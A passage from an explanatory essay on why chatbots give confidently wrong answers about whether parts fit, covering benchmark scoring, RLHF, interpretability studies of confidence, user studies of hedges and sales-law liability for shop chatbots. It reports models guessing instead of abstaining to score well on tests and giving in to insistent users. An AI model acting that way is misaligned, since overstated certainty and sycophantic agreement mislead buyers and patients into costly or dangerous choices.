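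The same team tested the incentive in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They gave four leading models from late 2025 4,326 factual questions, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, a model answered each question twice, compared the answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are each model's score without a penalty minus its score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

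| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Most people asking about brake pads would surely prefer the version of Gemini that is wrong 9% of the time, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers scores it ten points lower. Every model had the same problem. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard raised scores at every penalty they tried. Without the safeguard, all four models still guessed too much, and at penalties of 3 and 9 they scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

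This is good evidence that common tests make a more careful model look worse. It is weaker evidence that the tests caused the guessing, because the experiment rescored finished models and didn't train any under a different rule. Developers also don't seem to follow accuracy alone. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which Kalai and colleagues say scores slightly lower on accuracy than the older o4-mini but abstains often and makes many fewer errors.

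Another objection is that these tests reward a chatbot for answering, however certain it sounds. If a multiple-choice test records only the letter, "probably B" earns the same point as "definitely B". So the incentive explains why a chatbot names a brake pad when it should decline to answer, but not why it leaves out "probably".

The proposed scoring also suits ordinary use poorly, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Shoppers don't say how sure a chatbot should be before it answers. And sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves no obvious place for a conditional answer such as "fits if your front rotors measure 300 mm", which may be the best one available.

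### What human raters reward

After pretraining, developers commonly show people pairs of replies and ask which is better. They then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and adjust the chatbot so that its replies get high scores from the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Training on human ratings could favour confident text. Suppose a rater compares "Yes, these pads will fit your Tourer" with "They probably fit, but check the rotor size". The rater doesn't have the car and may not know that it came with two rotor sizes, so the first reply can look more helpful. If enough raters choose replies like the first, the reward model will learn to give a plain "yes" a higher score, and the chatbot trained on those scores will learn to write it.

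*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference, but it takes this from earlier work and doesn't test it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites evidence that raters prefer replies that agree with them. This is a different bias, but it would also favour "yes" when the user hopes for that answer.

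Comparisons of models before and after this later training give some indirect support. OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on a multiple-choice test, using the probabilities it gave each option. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) cites two more studies, which found that human-feedback training worsened overconfidence and that chatbots were often more overconfident than the pretrained models they came from.

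Stated confidence can rise a lot when a pretrained model is turned into a chatbot. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) report stated confidence for both pretrained models and their chatbot versions. The pretrained Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 19% and 52%, depending on the questions and set-up, while the chatbot version averaged 88%. The pretrained Qwen 2.5 7B averaged between 59% and 67%, and its chatbot version also averaged 88%. The experiment wasn't meant to compare the two versions, and the questions may have differed, but a gap this wide is unlikely to come from the questions alone.

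This evidence doesn't separate the raters' influence from that of other parts of the later training. That training also includes example conversations that developers want the chatbot to imitate, and confident examples could have the same effect. It has also reduced some kinds of hallucination, such as common misconceptions. It seems fairly well established that turning a text predictor into a chatbot can make it more overconfident, but it is less clear how much of this is due to raters' preference for confident answers.

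### Confidence inside the model

A chatbot might sound sure because it has no internal sign that an answer is doubtful, or because it has one and doesn't express it. Several studies from 2026 looked for such signs in models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each point in the text.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model works out the confidence it states while it is answering or only when someone asks for it. They mostly studied Google's Gemma 3 27B, which answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence. Their experiments suggested that the model works out its confidence at the line break straight after the answer, before it has processed the request for a rating.

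In one experiment, researchers copied the activations at that line break from a question with a low confidence rating into one with a high rating. The model's confidence fell, even though the question and answer hadn't changed. Swapping activations between two high-confidence questions didn't have this effect. In another experiment, they cut the connections that let the model draw directly on the question and answer as it produced its rating. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did, while cutting the connection to the line break changed about 21%.

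The model seems to form a confidence signal as it answers, store it, and retrieve it when asked how confident it is. The stored signal explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while the probabilities of the words in the answer explained only 10%. Kumaran and colleagues found similar storage in two other models, but they describe it as the main mechanism, not the only one.

If chatbots work the same way, a chatbot that says a pad "fits" may also internally estimate how good its answer is, even if the user never asks it to. That estimate may not reflect the answer's accuracy.

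Miao and Ungar studied three smaller models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They asked each question 50 times to measure how often a model answered correctly, then looked for a direction in the model's activations that tracked this rate. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one direction had a 0.80 correlation with accuracy, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. A separate direction tracked the model's stated confidence.

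The directions for stated confidence and accuracy were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Moving the model's activations along one direction therefore barely moves them along the other. This suggests that stated confidence doesn't simply come from the model's accuracy signal. The two could still be related, because both signals can rise and fall together across real questions.

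The relationship was worse when the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. On a related measure, similarity was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem. Chatbots usually answer and express confidence together, so this could matter a great deal if it also holds for larger models.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the model components that raise confidence when the answer is wrong. They took wrong answers that two 3-billion-parameter models had rated highly, replaced each with the correct answer, and kept the rest of the text the same. They ran the search on cases where this swap sharply lowered the model's confidence, meaning its confidence was higher for the wrong answer than for the correct one.

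A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for much of the excess confidence, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions. Weakening ten of them reduced the Llama model's ECE on one set from 0.570 to 0.020. That drop overstates the improvement, because the Brier score was still 0.161. The chatbot that told every Tourer owner "80%" had nearly the same two scores, although its confidence ratings were no help in telling wrong answers from right ones. Weakening the components may mostly have lowered every rating. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, ECE fell by less, 33% for one model and 57% for the other.

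*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the three studies together as evidence of a "readout failure", meaning that the model has useful information but doesn't express it. Cacioli's own measurements of Gemma 3 4B fit this description. The model reported close to maximum confidence for nearly 98% of its answers, and its ratings hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554). A simple classifier that used the model's activations separated them much better (0.805).

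The evidence of a readout failure is fairly strong for small models. The failure may be a smaller part of the problem in the best commercial models, whose stated confidence is often more informative. The studies measured confidence ratings that models gave on request, so they don't directly explain why an ordinary reply says "fits" instead of "probably fits". They also don't show how the faulty readout arose. Zhao and colleagues suspect the later stages of training and suggest comparing the same model at each stage.

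### Missing details, insistent users and shop assistants

A better readout might not help with the Tourer. If most of the training text about 2019 Tourers is about cars with 300 mm rotors, a model could have a strong internal signal that the 300 mm pads are right, because for most owners they are. They might not fit this driver's car because of a detail the driver hasn't mentioned.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out cases where the question doesn't show what the user meant. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. The answer fits the words of the question, so it doesn't count as an error in their proofs. Their point about scoring still applies, because a test that accepts only one answer gives no credit for asking what the user meant.

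There is good evidence that models fill in missing details without saying so. In the test by Sadi and colleagues, the models rarely stated what they had assumed. Kalai and colleagues open their 2026 paper with another case. They asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" and gave no context. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked where the user had seen the letters. ChatGPT said that the meaning depended on context but still made one up. The reason models fill gaps like this is less certain. The most common version of a product probably dominates the training text, but that is a conjecture.

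The evidence is mixed on whether chatbots give in to insistent users. If raters reward agreement, a chatbot may learn to give in when a user pushes for a yes. Grok dropped the correct faucet brand after Greenspun questioned it, and ChatGPT told Jalopnik's writer that the lifter job was "absolutely" possible when asked a leading question. But these are single conversations, and Grok might have changed its answer anyway. In experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, by contrast, models were less confident in an answer when it appeared to come from the user. However, those users only proposed an answer without arguing for it, which is a different kind of pressure from writing "I've already bought them, they fit, right?"

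The most speculative explanation is that shop chatbots say yes in order to sell. A shop can give its chatbot hidden instructions, and one told to recommend a product in every reply would have little room to abstain. But shops also pay for returns, so they have a reason to want accurate answers about fit. The complaints about Rufus are inconclusive, because one was about a wrong "no", which is unlikely to help sell a product. A fair test would be to ask the same model the same fit questions, once with neutral instructions and once with a shop's, and count how often it said "yes" without enough information in each case.

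## How do people react to certain and to hedged answers?

A model may have a useful internal sign of doubt, but this helps the user only if the reply conveys it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much people can tell from the reply alone. They showed 122 people in the United States questions that a model had answered, along with its ordinary explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o had answered trivia.

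On the exam questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. This is partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%, so anyone used to a more reliable chatbot would have guessed too high.

People were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the choice of questions doesn't explain this so easily. Their AUROC was about 0.6 for all three models, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers therefore didn't get most of the information about which answers were doubtful.

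In a second experiment, with 179 other people, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They also came in three lengths, with medians of 115, 34 and nine words for GPT-3.5. People were most confident when the explanation began with "I am sure" and least confident when it began with "I am not sure". Their confidence also rose with length, but longer explanations didn't help them spot errors. A chatbot that follows "these pads fit your Tourer" with three paragraphs about calipers may therefore sound more convincing even if it hasn't checked the rotor size.

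*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong, while links to sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to agree, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low internal probability. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is promising, but it's a simulation, and nobody in the study used a chatbot that adjusted its wording this way.

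### What "should fit" means to a reader

People agree fairly well that "sure" is stronger than "somewhat sure", but they agree much less on how strong either is. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean. "Should fit" is also ambiguous, because it can mean "I expect it to fit" or "the catalogue lists it as fitting".

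These differences can change what people do. Suppose checking the Tourer's rotors takes half an hour and returning the wrong pads takes two hours. Checking is worth the time if the chance of a misfit is above 25%. A driver who reads "should fit" as a 90% chance of fitting won't check, while one who reads it as 70% will.

Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", but they disagreed about what the percentage measured. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

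Hedging words don't specify how large the doubt is, and a bare percentage can leave it unclear what is in doubt. If the chatbot has a source for the figure, it can avoid both problems by saying "About 80% of 2019 Tourers take these pads."

### Do hedges protect people from wrong answers?

The best-known experiment on this question is *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The answers were real replies from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of them were wrong. For two of the groups, the researchers added a hedge to half of the answers at random, so the hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were correct. Everyone could follow links or search the internet.

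| What people saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but…" | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Half with "It's not clear, but…" | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The first-person hedge clearly helped, as people agreed with the AI less often (74.8% of the time, down from 80.9%) and got more answers right. The impersonal hedge had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people who saw either hedge still did much worse than people who never saw the AI.

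Within the groups that saw hedges, people did worse on right answers that were hedged. With the impersonal wording, their accuracy was 94.8% on right answers without a hedge and 83.1% on those with one. On wrong answers, it was 32.8% without a hedge and 48.0% with one. Comparing the groups hides the drop on right answers, because people who saw hedges did as well overall where the AI was right as people who saw none. Perhaps people who sometimes see a chatbot hedge take an answer without a hedge as more likely to be right.

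Whether a hedge helps therefore depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and people respond as they did here. Adding the impersonal hedge to an answer chosen at random would lower their accuracy by about six percentage points (0.8 × 11.7 − 0.2 × 15.2 = 6.3). With the first-person hedge, the loss would be about one point. If the chatbot put the impersonal hedge on all its wrong answers and no others, their accuracy would rise by about three points.

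Real hedges fall in between. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, and at those rates the gains and losses would roughly cancel out. This estimate is rough because Kim and colleagues' breakdown was exploratory and they chose unusually hard questions. Still, it suggests that telling a chatbot to hedge more won't help much unless it hedges the answers that are wrong.

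In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) show how people can react to well-placed warnings. They asked people to imagine running a delivery service and choose between pairs of SUVs. The better SUV in each pair was the one with more cargo space for its length, with the rear seats folded down.

In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. People using the AI tool took about half as long and enjoyed it more, and on routine pairs both groups chose equally well. The last pair included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the AI tool often gave the cargo space with the seats up. As in the Tourer problem, the figure was real but applied to the wrong condition. Only 47% of people using the AI tool chose the right vehicle, compared with 93% using ordinary search. Nobody who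 got the wrong figure asked for it again, and the two groups rated their tools equally reliable.

The second experiment gave 120 people an AI tool based on GPT-3. For some, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult pair, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when high-confidence measurements were also highlighted in green. Most of the improvement came from people who asked again.

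The researchers made the warnings unusually helpful by giving the model correct measurements for everything except the first search on the difficult pair. The red marks therefore tended to appear where the errors were, and asking again usually produced the right figure. A shopper who asks an ordinary chatbot again may get the same wrong answer.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The other groups saw the model's real scores for the whole answer, for each step of the argument or for each word. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group.

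Two of the displays may have made people less careful. Scores for each word raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step reduced link-clicking from 56% of questions to 32%, and also reduced web searches. One participant saw no need to check because the AI had summarised "all key information". Red marks helped SUV buyers but not these participants, most likely because the SUV marks picked out a few deciding numbers that were often wrong, while models' real scores are often too confident.

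### Do people prefer a confident chatbot?

A company might worry that an honest chatbot will lose customers to one that always sounds sure, and Kim and colleagues found some support for this. People who saw "I'm not sure, but…" were less keen to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges), and one called it "very non-committal". The impersonal hedge didn't have this effect, but it also protected people less. The hedged answers were right as often as the others, though, and people might mind hedges less if hedges helped them spot wrong answers.

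In a much larger experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 Americans each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and most came with a sign of high or low confidence. People rated the high-confidence answers slightly more accurate, at 3.77 out of 5 compared with 3.62. They also rated correct answers higher than wrong ones, by almost exactly the same amount.

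The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was right, which affected trust far more than the confidence signs did. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Overall, trust fell further among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41). Some of that difference may be because the high-confidence group started with more trust.

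This suggests that sounding certain helps a parts shop until the part arrives and the customer finds out whether it fits. If it doesn't, a confident "yes" won't help. But the participants only rated screenshots, so the experiment can't show whether they would have come back.

None of these experiments let people choose between a cautious chatbot and a confident one, so the claim that users would switch to the confident one is still a guess. The shopper at AutoZone believed an AI over the employee in front of him, but it is unclear from his story whether the chatbot's tone was the reason.

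### Do disclaimers work?

Many chatbots display a permanent notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Unlike a hedge, the notice is the same for every answer, so users can't use it to work out which answers to check.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on what makes people question a chatbot's answer, and finds that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial it describes, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as much with the usual warning as without it. Another experiment gave 400 people AI advice on logic and estimation problems and compared a permanent disclaimer with two other measures. All three reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some set-ups, but they generally didn't make people better at choosing which advice to follow.

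Warnings about particular weaknesses look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which people caught more errors after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. By analogy, "I often miss brake sizes that depend on the towing package" would give a Tourer owner something to check, unlike "AI can make mistakes."

People may stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day, but there is little direct evidence of this for chatbots. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports signs of it from a small study in which 52 people each rated about ten paragraphs of advice, some with disclaimers. The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. But they rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings can't have measured attention to the warning. A single sitting also can't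 show what happens after months of use. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence in the information.

Most people know that chatbots make mistakes. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 regular users, only 39 said they never checked an answer, and 14 said they always checked. Asking the chatbot how confident it was came near the bottom of the list of ways to check.

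People may also overstate how much they check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants who were given AI answers said they had used the linked sources for roughly two-thirds of the questions, but they clicked a link for only about a third. Some had read only the titles of the links.

### Shopping, repairs and doses

None of these experiments had people buy a part, repair something or take a medicine. The SUV study comes closest because people compared physical products, but their pay didn't depend on choosing well. Someone about to spend $200 might check more carefully, or might rush because their car is already taken apart.

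The experiments also supplied complete questions, whereas a real user has to describe the problem. Blanchard and colleagues summarise a study of 1,298 people in which three models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary resources. A Tourer owner who doesn't mention the towing package could get a poor answer from a chatbot that does well in tests.

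Unlike most participants, people buying parts can often test the answer. A driver can hold the new pad against the old one before fitting it, and return it if the shapes differ. A wrong "yes" then delays the repair by a few days and perhaps costs the driver postage, and the driver learns not to trust that chatbot about brakes. Such checks don't catch every fault. For example, the thin rotors that GM recalled bolted on properly, and the cars braked normally at first.

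A patient can't safely test a dose this way. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the wrong answer about the blood pressure drug labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct 100 mg. People were more sceptical of medical answers in general, but they didn't seem any better at spotting the wrong ones than they were with answers about houseplants or physics. They learned which answers were wrong only because the researchers told them.

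## Who bears the loss when a seller's chatbot says a part will fit?

A driver who can return the wrong brake pads loses little. The loss grows if a garage has already charged for fitting them or if they have damaged something. If the shop's own chatbot said the pads would fit, sales law mostly puts the loss on the shop, though how much the buyer gets back varies a lot.

Suppose a shopper asks the chatbot on a shop's website whether a drain pump will fit their model X washing machine, and it replies "Yes." The shopper buys the pump for $60 and pays a repairer $90 to install it. But the washing machine's maker sold two versions under the same model number, and the pump suits the other one. It bolts on but leaks, ruining $700 worth of flooring.

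### What the law makes of a plain "yes"

Nearly every American state has adopted the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law. Under section 2-313, a seller's statement of fact or promise about goods is an express warranty if it becomes part of the bargain. New York's version, *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (New York State Senate, 2014), doesn't require the seller to use the word "guarantee" or to intend a warranty. The chatbot's "yes" is a statement that this pump fits model X, and it probably became part of the bargain because the shopper asked before paying.

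A seller's opinion or praise creates no warranty, so a shop that says "This is a great pump" has not warranted anything. "It should fit" is harder to classify, because a court could read it as an opinion or as a cautious statement of fact. OregonLaws' *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample* notes a case in which a seller's claim that a hay baler was two years old and had only one year's use was a warranty. Whether a part fits seems closer to the baler's age than to praise, because someone can check it.

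Section 2-315 adds an implied warranty, which can arise even if the chatbot says nothing false. It applies if the seller has reason to know the buyer's particular purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgment to choose suitable goods. The shopper's question reveals the purpose, but it may not count as a particular one. The official comment, which the D.C. Council prints with its version, distinguishes particular purposes from ordinary ones and gives climbing mountains as an example of a particular purpose for shoes. Draining a washing machine is an ordinary purpose for a drain pump.

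Courts often read the section more generously than that. An article from the professional network TAGAlliances describes a buyer who used a lift table for ordinary lifting, but in a wet place the manufacturer knew about. The table failed, and a federal appeals court upheld the damages.

The shopper must also have relied on the seller's judgment. According to the official comment, a buyer who insists on a particular brand isn't relying on that judgment, but a buyer can be relying on it if the seller recommended the branded product as adequate. The shopper picked a pump and asked the shop to confirm it, which falls between those two cases. An express warranty claim is therefore easier to make.

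The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/771* (2019) sets out what sellers owe consumers. It defines "compatibility" as the ability of goods to function, without converting anything, with the "hardware or software" normally used with goods of that type. This wording suits a printer and a laptop better than a pump and a washing machine, and the directive doesn't specify whether an appliance counts as hardware.

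The shopper can avoid that argument by relying on another rule. Goods must be fit for any particular purpose that the consumer made known by the time of the contract, if the seller "has given acceptance". The shopper's question made the purpose known, and "yes" is about as clear an acceptance as a seller could give. The shop would have accepted nothing if the chatbot had answered "I can't tell without the serial number", and a "yes" the day after the purchase would have come too late for this rule.

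Under section 10 of Britain's *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, if a consumer makes the purpose known, directly or by implication, the contract includes a term that the goods are reasonably fit for it, even if the trader never accepted that purpose. The term doesn't apply if the consumer doesn't rely on the trader's skill or judgment, or if relying on it would be unreasonable. A British shopper who mentioned model X and got a vague reply might therefore still have a claim where a French one did not. Under section 11, what the trader tells the consumer about the goods' main characteristics also becomes a term of the contract, and the machine a spare part fits is arguably its main characteristic.

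Under all three systems, the shopper doesn't have to prove that the shop was careless. A shop that consulted a good catalogue is still in breach if it passed on the catalogue's mistake.

The shop's best argument may be that the chatbot's "yes" was true of model X as the shopper described it, because the pump fits one version. That argument would be weak if the shop knew about both versions and didn't ask which one the shopper had. It would be stronger if the shopper had typed the wrong model number, because the chatbot would then have answered about a different machine. The European Union lets each member state decide how far a consumer's contribution to the problem reduces the remedy.

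### How much of the $850 comes back

The three systems agree more about the "yes" than about the bill. If the claim succeeds, the likely position is roughly this:

| Loss | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump, $60 | Yes | Yes, if the shop can't supply one that fits | Yes, if the shopper rejects it within 30 days |
| Repairer, $90 | Yes, unless the terms of sale validly exclude it | Partly under the directive, or under national law | Probably, as damages |
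| Floor, $700 | Yes, unless the terms of sale validly exclude it | Under national law | Probably, as damages |

American sellers can limit what they pay for a broken warranty without disclaiming the warranty. Terms of sale often restrict the buyer to a refund or replacement and exclude "consequential" losses, such as a damaged floor. The Uniform Commercial Code generally allows this unless the exclusion is unconscionable, so a shopper could prove that the chatbot's "yes" was a warranty and still get only a $60 refund.

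Under the EU directive, a seller who replaces faulty goods that the consumer has already installed must also remove them and install the replacements, or pay for that work. This rule is awkward to apply to a part that doesn't fit, because another copy of the same pump would leak too. For the rule to cover the labour, a court would have to accept a different pump, made for the shopper's version of model X, as the "replacement". Otherwise the shopper can end the contract, return the pump at the seller's expense and get a refund, but has to claim the other $790 under national law on damages, which the directive does not change.

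The shop may be able to pass the cost on. The directive gives a seller a right of redress against someone earlier in the chain of sales whose act or omission caused the problem. That might be a pump maker that supplied wrong fitment data. The company that built the chatbot never sold the pump, so the shop's claim against it would probably depend on their contract.

### Does it matter that software said it?

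None of these provisions mentions chatbots. The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal and concerned a plane fare.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that a traveller who had already flown could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within a week, and learned that the airline didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to refund the difference in fare.

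Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this implied that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, "whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot".

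The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, which requires five things:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care. It did, because one was selling a service to the other.
2. What it told the customer was untrue or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot.
3. The company was negligent. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
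4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another, and didn't have to double-check.
5. The customer lost money as a result. Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada also pointed to its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal rejected that defence. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The damages seem to be C$20 too low. The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and one of the reduced fares comes to C$464.23, not C$474.23.)

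The ruling has little formal authority. Business Law Today noted that it is "not a court decision", and the law professor Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the airline didn't explain its main argument. A better-prepared company might at least make a tribunal analyse the problem more closely. Even so, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) used the case to introduce the subject to South African readers more than two years later, which suggests there is little else to cite.

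The reasoning applies only partly to the pump. Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's own policy, which the airline knew and the customer didn't. Whether a pump fits also depends on the customer's machine, so a shop could argue that it was less reasonable for the customer to rely on a one-word answer. A shop whose chatbot asked for the serial number and checked a good catalogue could also argue that it had taken reasonable care. That would be a defence to negligence but not to a warranty claim, so sales law is usually the better route for someone who bought a part.

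*KI-Chatbots* (2026), a German article on the risks for insurance brokers, cites a later, similar judgment by the Oberlandesgericht Hamm, an appeal court, as showing that firms are responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. In Germany, that judgment will carry far more weight than a small-claims decision from Canada.

It probably won't help a shop much to object that an outside company built its chatbot and wrote its instructions. In *Autzen v. Taylor Lumber Sales* (1977), also noted on OregonLaws, a seller who brought a third party's statement into the bargaining was bound by it as a warranty. A shop that puts another company's chatbot on its product pages seems to do the same.

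### Disputes that never reached a judge

Some companies have paid without a ruling. Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026) reports that the Swiss phone provider GoMo repaid 44 francs after its chatbot led to a wrong bill and the customer disputed it for weeks.

A dispute in Toronto involved more money. A customer named Giacomelli asked the dealership BMW Toronto about selling back a 2021 X3. Its chatbot, Quinn, offered C$27,162.79, exactly what Giacomelli still owed on the car. An employee then called to withdraw the offer. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026), the dealership said the chatbot had confused the loan balance with the purchase price. The dealership offered C$20,000 instead, but reinstated the original figure after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

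Ontario's Used Car Dealers Association (UCDA) thinks the dealership could have refused. Its *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?* argues that Giacomelli never accepted the offer. He asked for more, which in contract law rejects the offer and makes a new one, and the dealership withdrew before the two sides agreed. The association also doubts that a chatbot can make such a contract, since Ontario requires salespeople to register and such contracts to be written and signed.

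The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* reports that when Giacomelli asked for C$28,000, Quinn allegedly replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested coming in that afternoon to "lock in". A court might have had to decide whether that was an acceptance, but the dealership honored the deal, so the case is evidence about bad publicity rather than the law. According to Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000*, the dealership now lets only human employees present buyback offers.

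A mistake about fit is also harder to take back than a mistaken offer. The dealership caught Quinn's error before anyone paid, but a shop usually learns that a "yes" was wrong only after the customer has bought the part and tried to install it.

### Can a disclaimer cancel the "yes"?

The pump shop's chat window might display the warning "AI answers may contain errors. Please confirm fit before ordering." Whether this protects the shop depends on the country and the shopper's legal claim.

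Under American law, a disclaimer fails if a court can't reasonably read it as consistent with an express warranty (section 2-316, in the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties*, 2014). The rule is meant to protect buyers from "unexpected and unbargained language of disclaimer", according to the official comments reproduced in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*. It's difficult to read "yes, it fits" and "we don't promise that it fits" as consistent.

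The shop's better argument is that no warranty arose, because a shopper who had just read the warning wouldn't have treated the chatbot's "yes" as part of the bargain. This argument is more plausible if the warning appears next to the answer than at the bottom of a page of terms.

Implied warranties are easier to exclude. The shop can use general wording, including "as is", but a written exclusion of the warranty of fitness has to be conspicuous. The test, according to Butler Snow's *Leveraging the UCC for Sellers*, is whether a reasonable person "ought to have noticed it", and courts consider the size, colour and placement of the text. Small grey print under a chat window might fail. Some states are stricter. Vermont doesn't enforce exclusions of these implied warranties for new consumer goods, according to FindLaw's *Exclusion or modification of warranties*.

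A clause in the terms of sale may protect an American shop better than a notice in the chat window. The official comments mention "lack of authority" clauses, which say that salespeople can't make promises on the seller's behalf. Another common clause makes the written terms the entire agreement, which can keep earlier statements from being used in court. A shop could try to apply both clauses to its chatbot, but it would have to explain why customers shouldn't rely on a chatbot it installed to answer their questions.

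EU law makes it harder for the shop to avoid the loss through its terms. A term that takes away the consumer's rights under the directive doesn't bind the consumer, so once the shop has accepted the shopper's purpose for the part, its terms can't undo that acceptance. The shop could still argue that a chatbot's "yes" wasn't acceptance if it appeared under a warning to confirm the fit.

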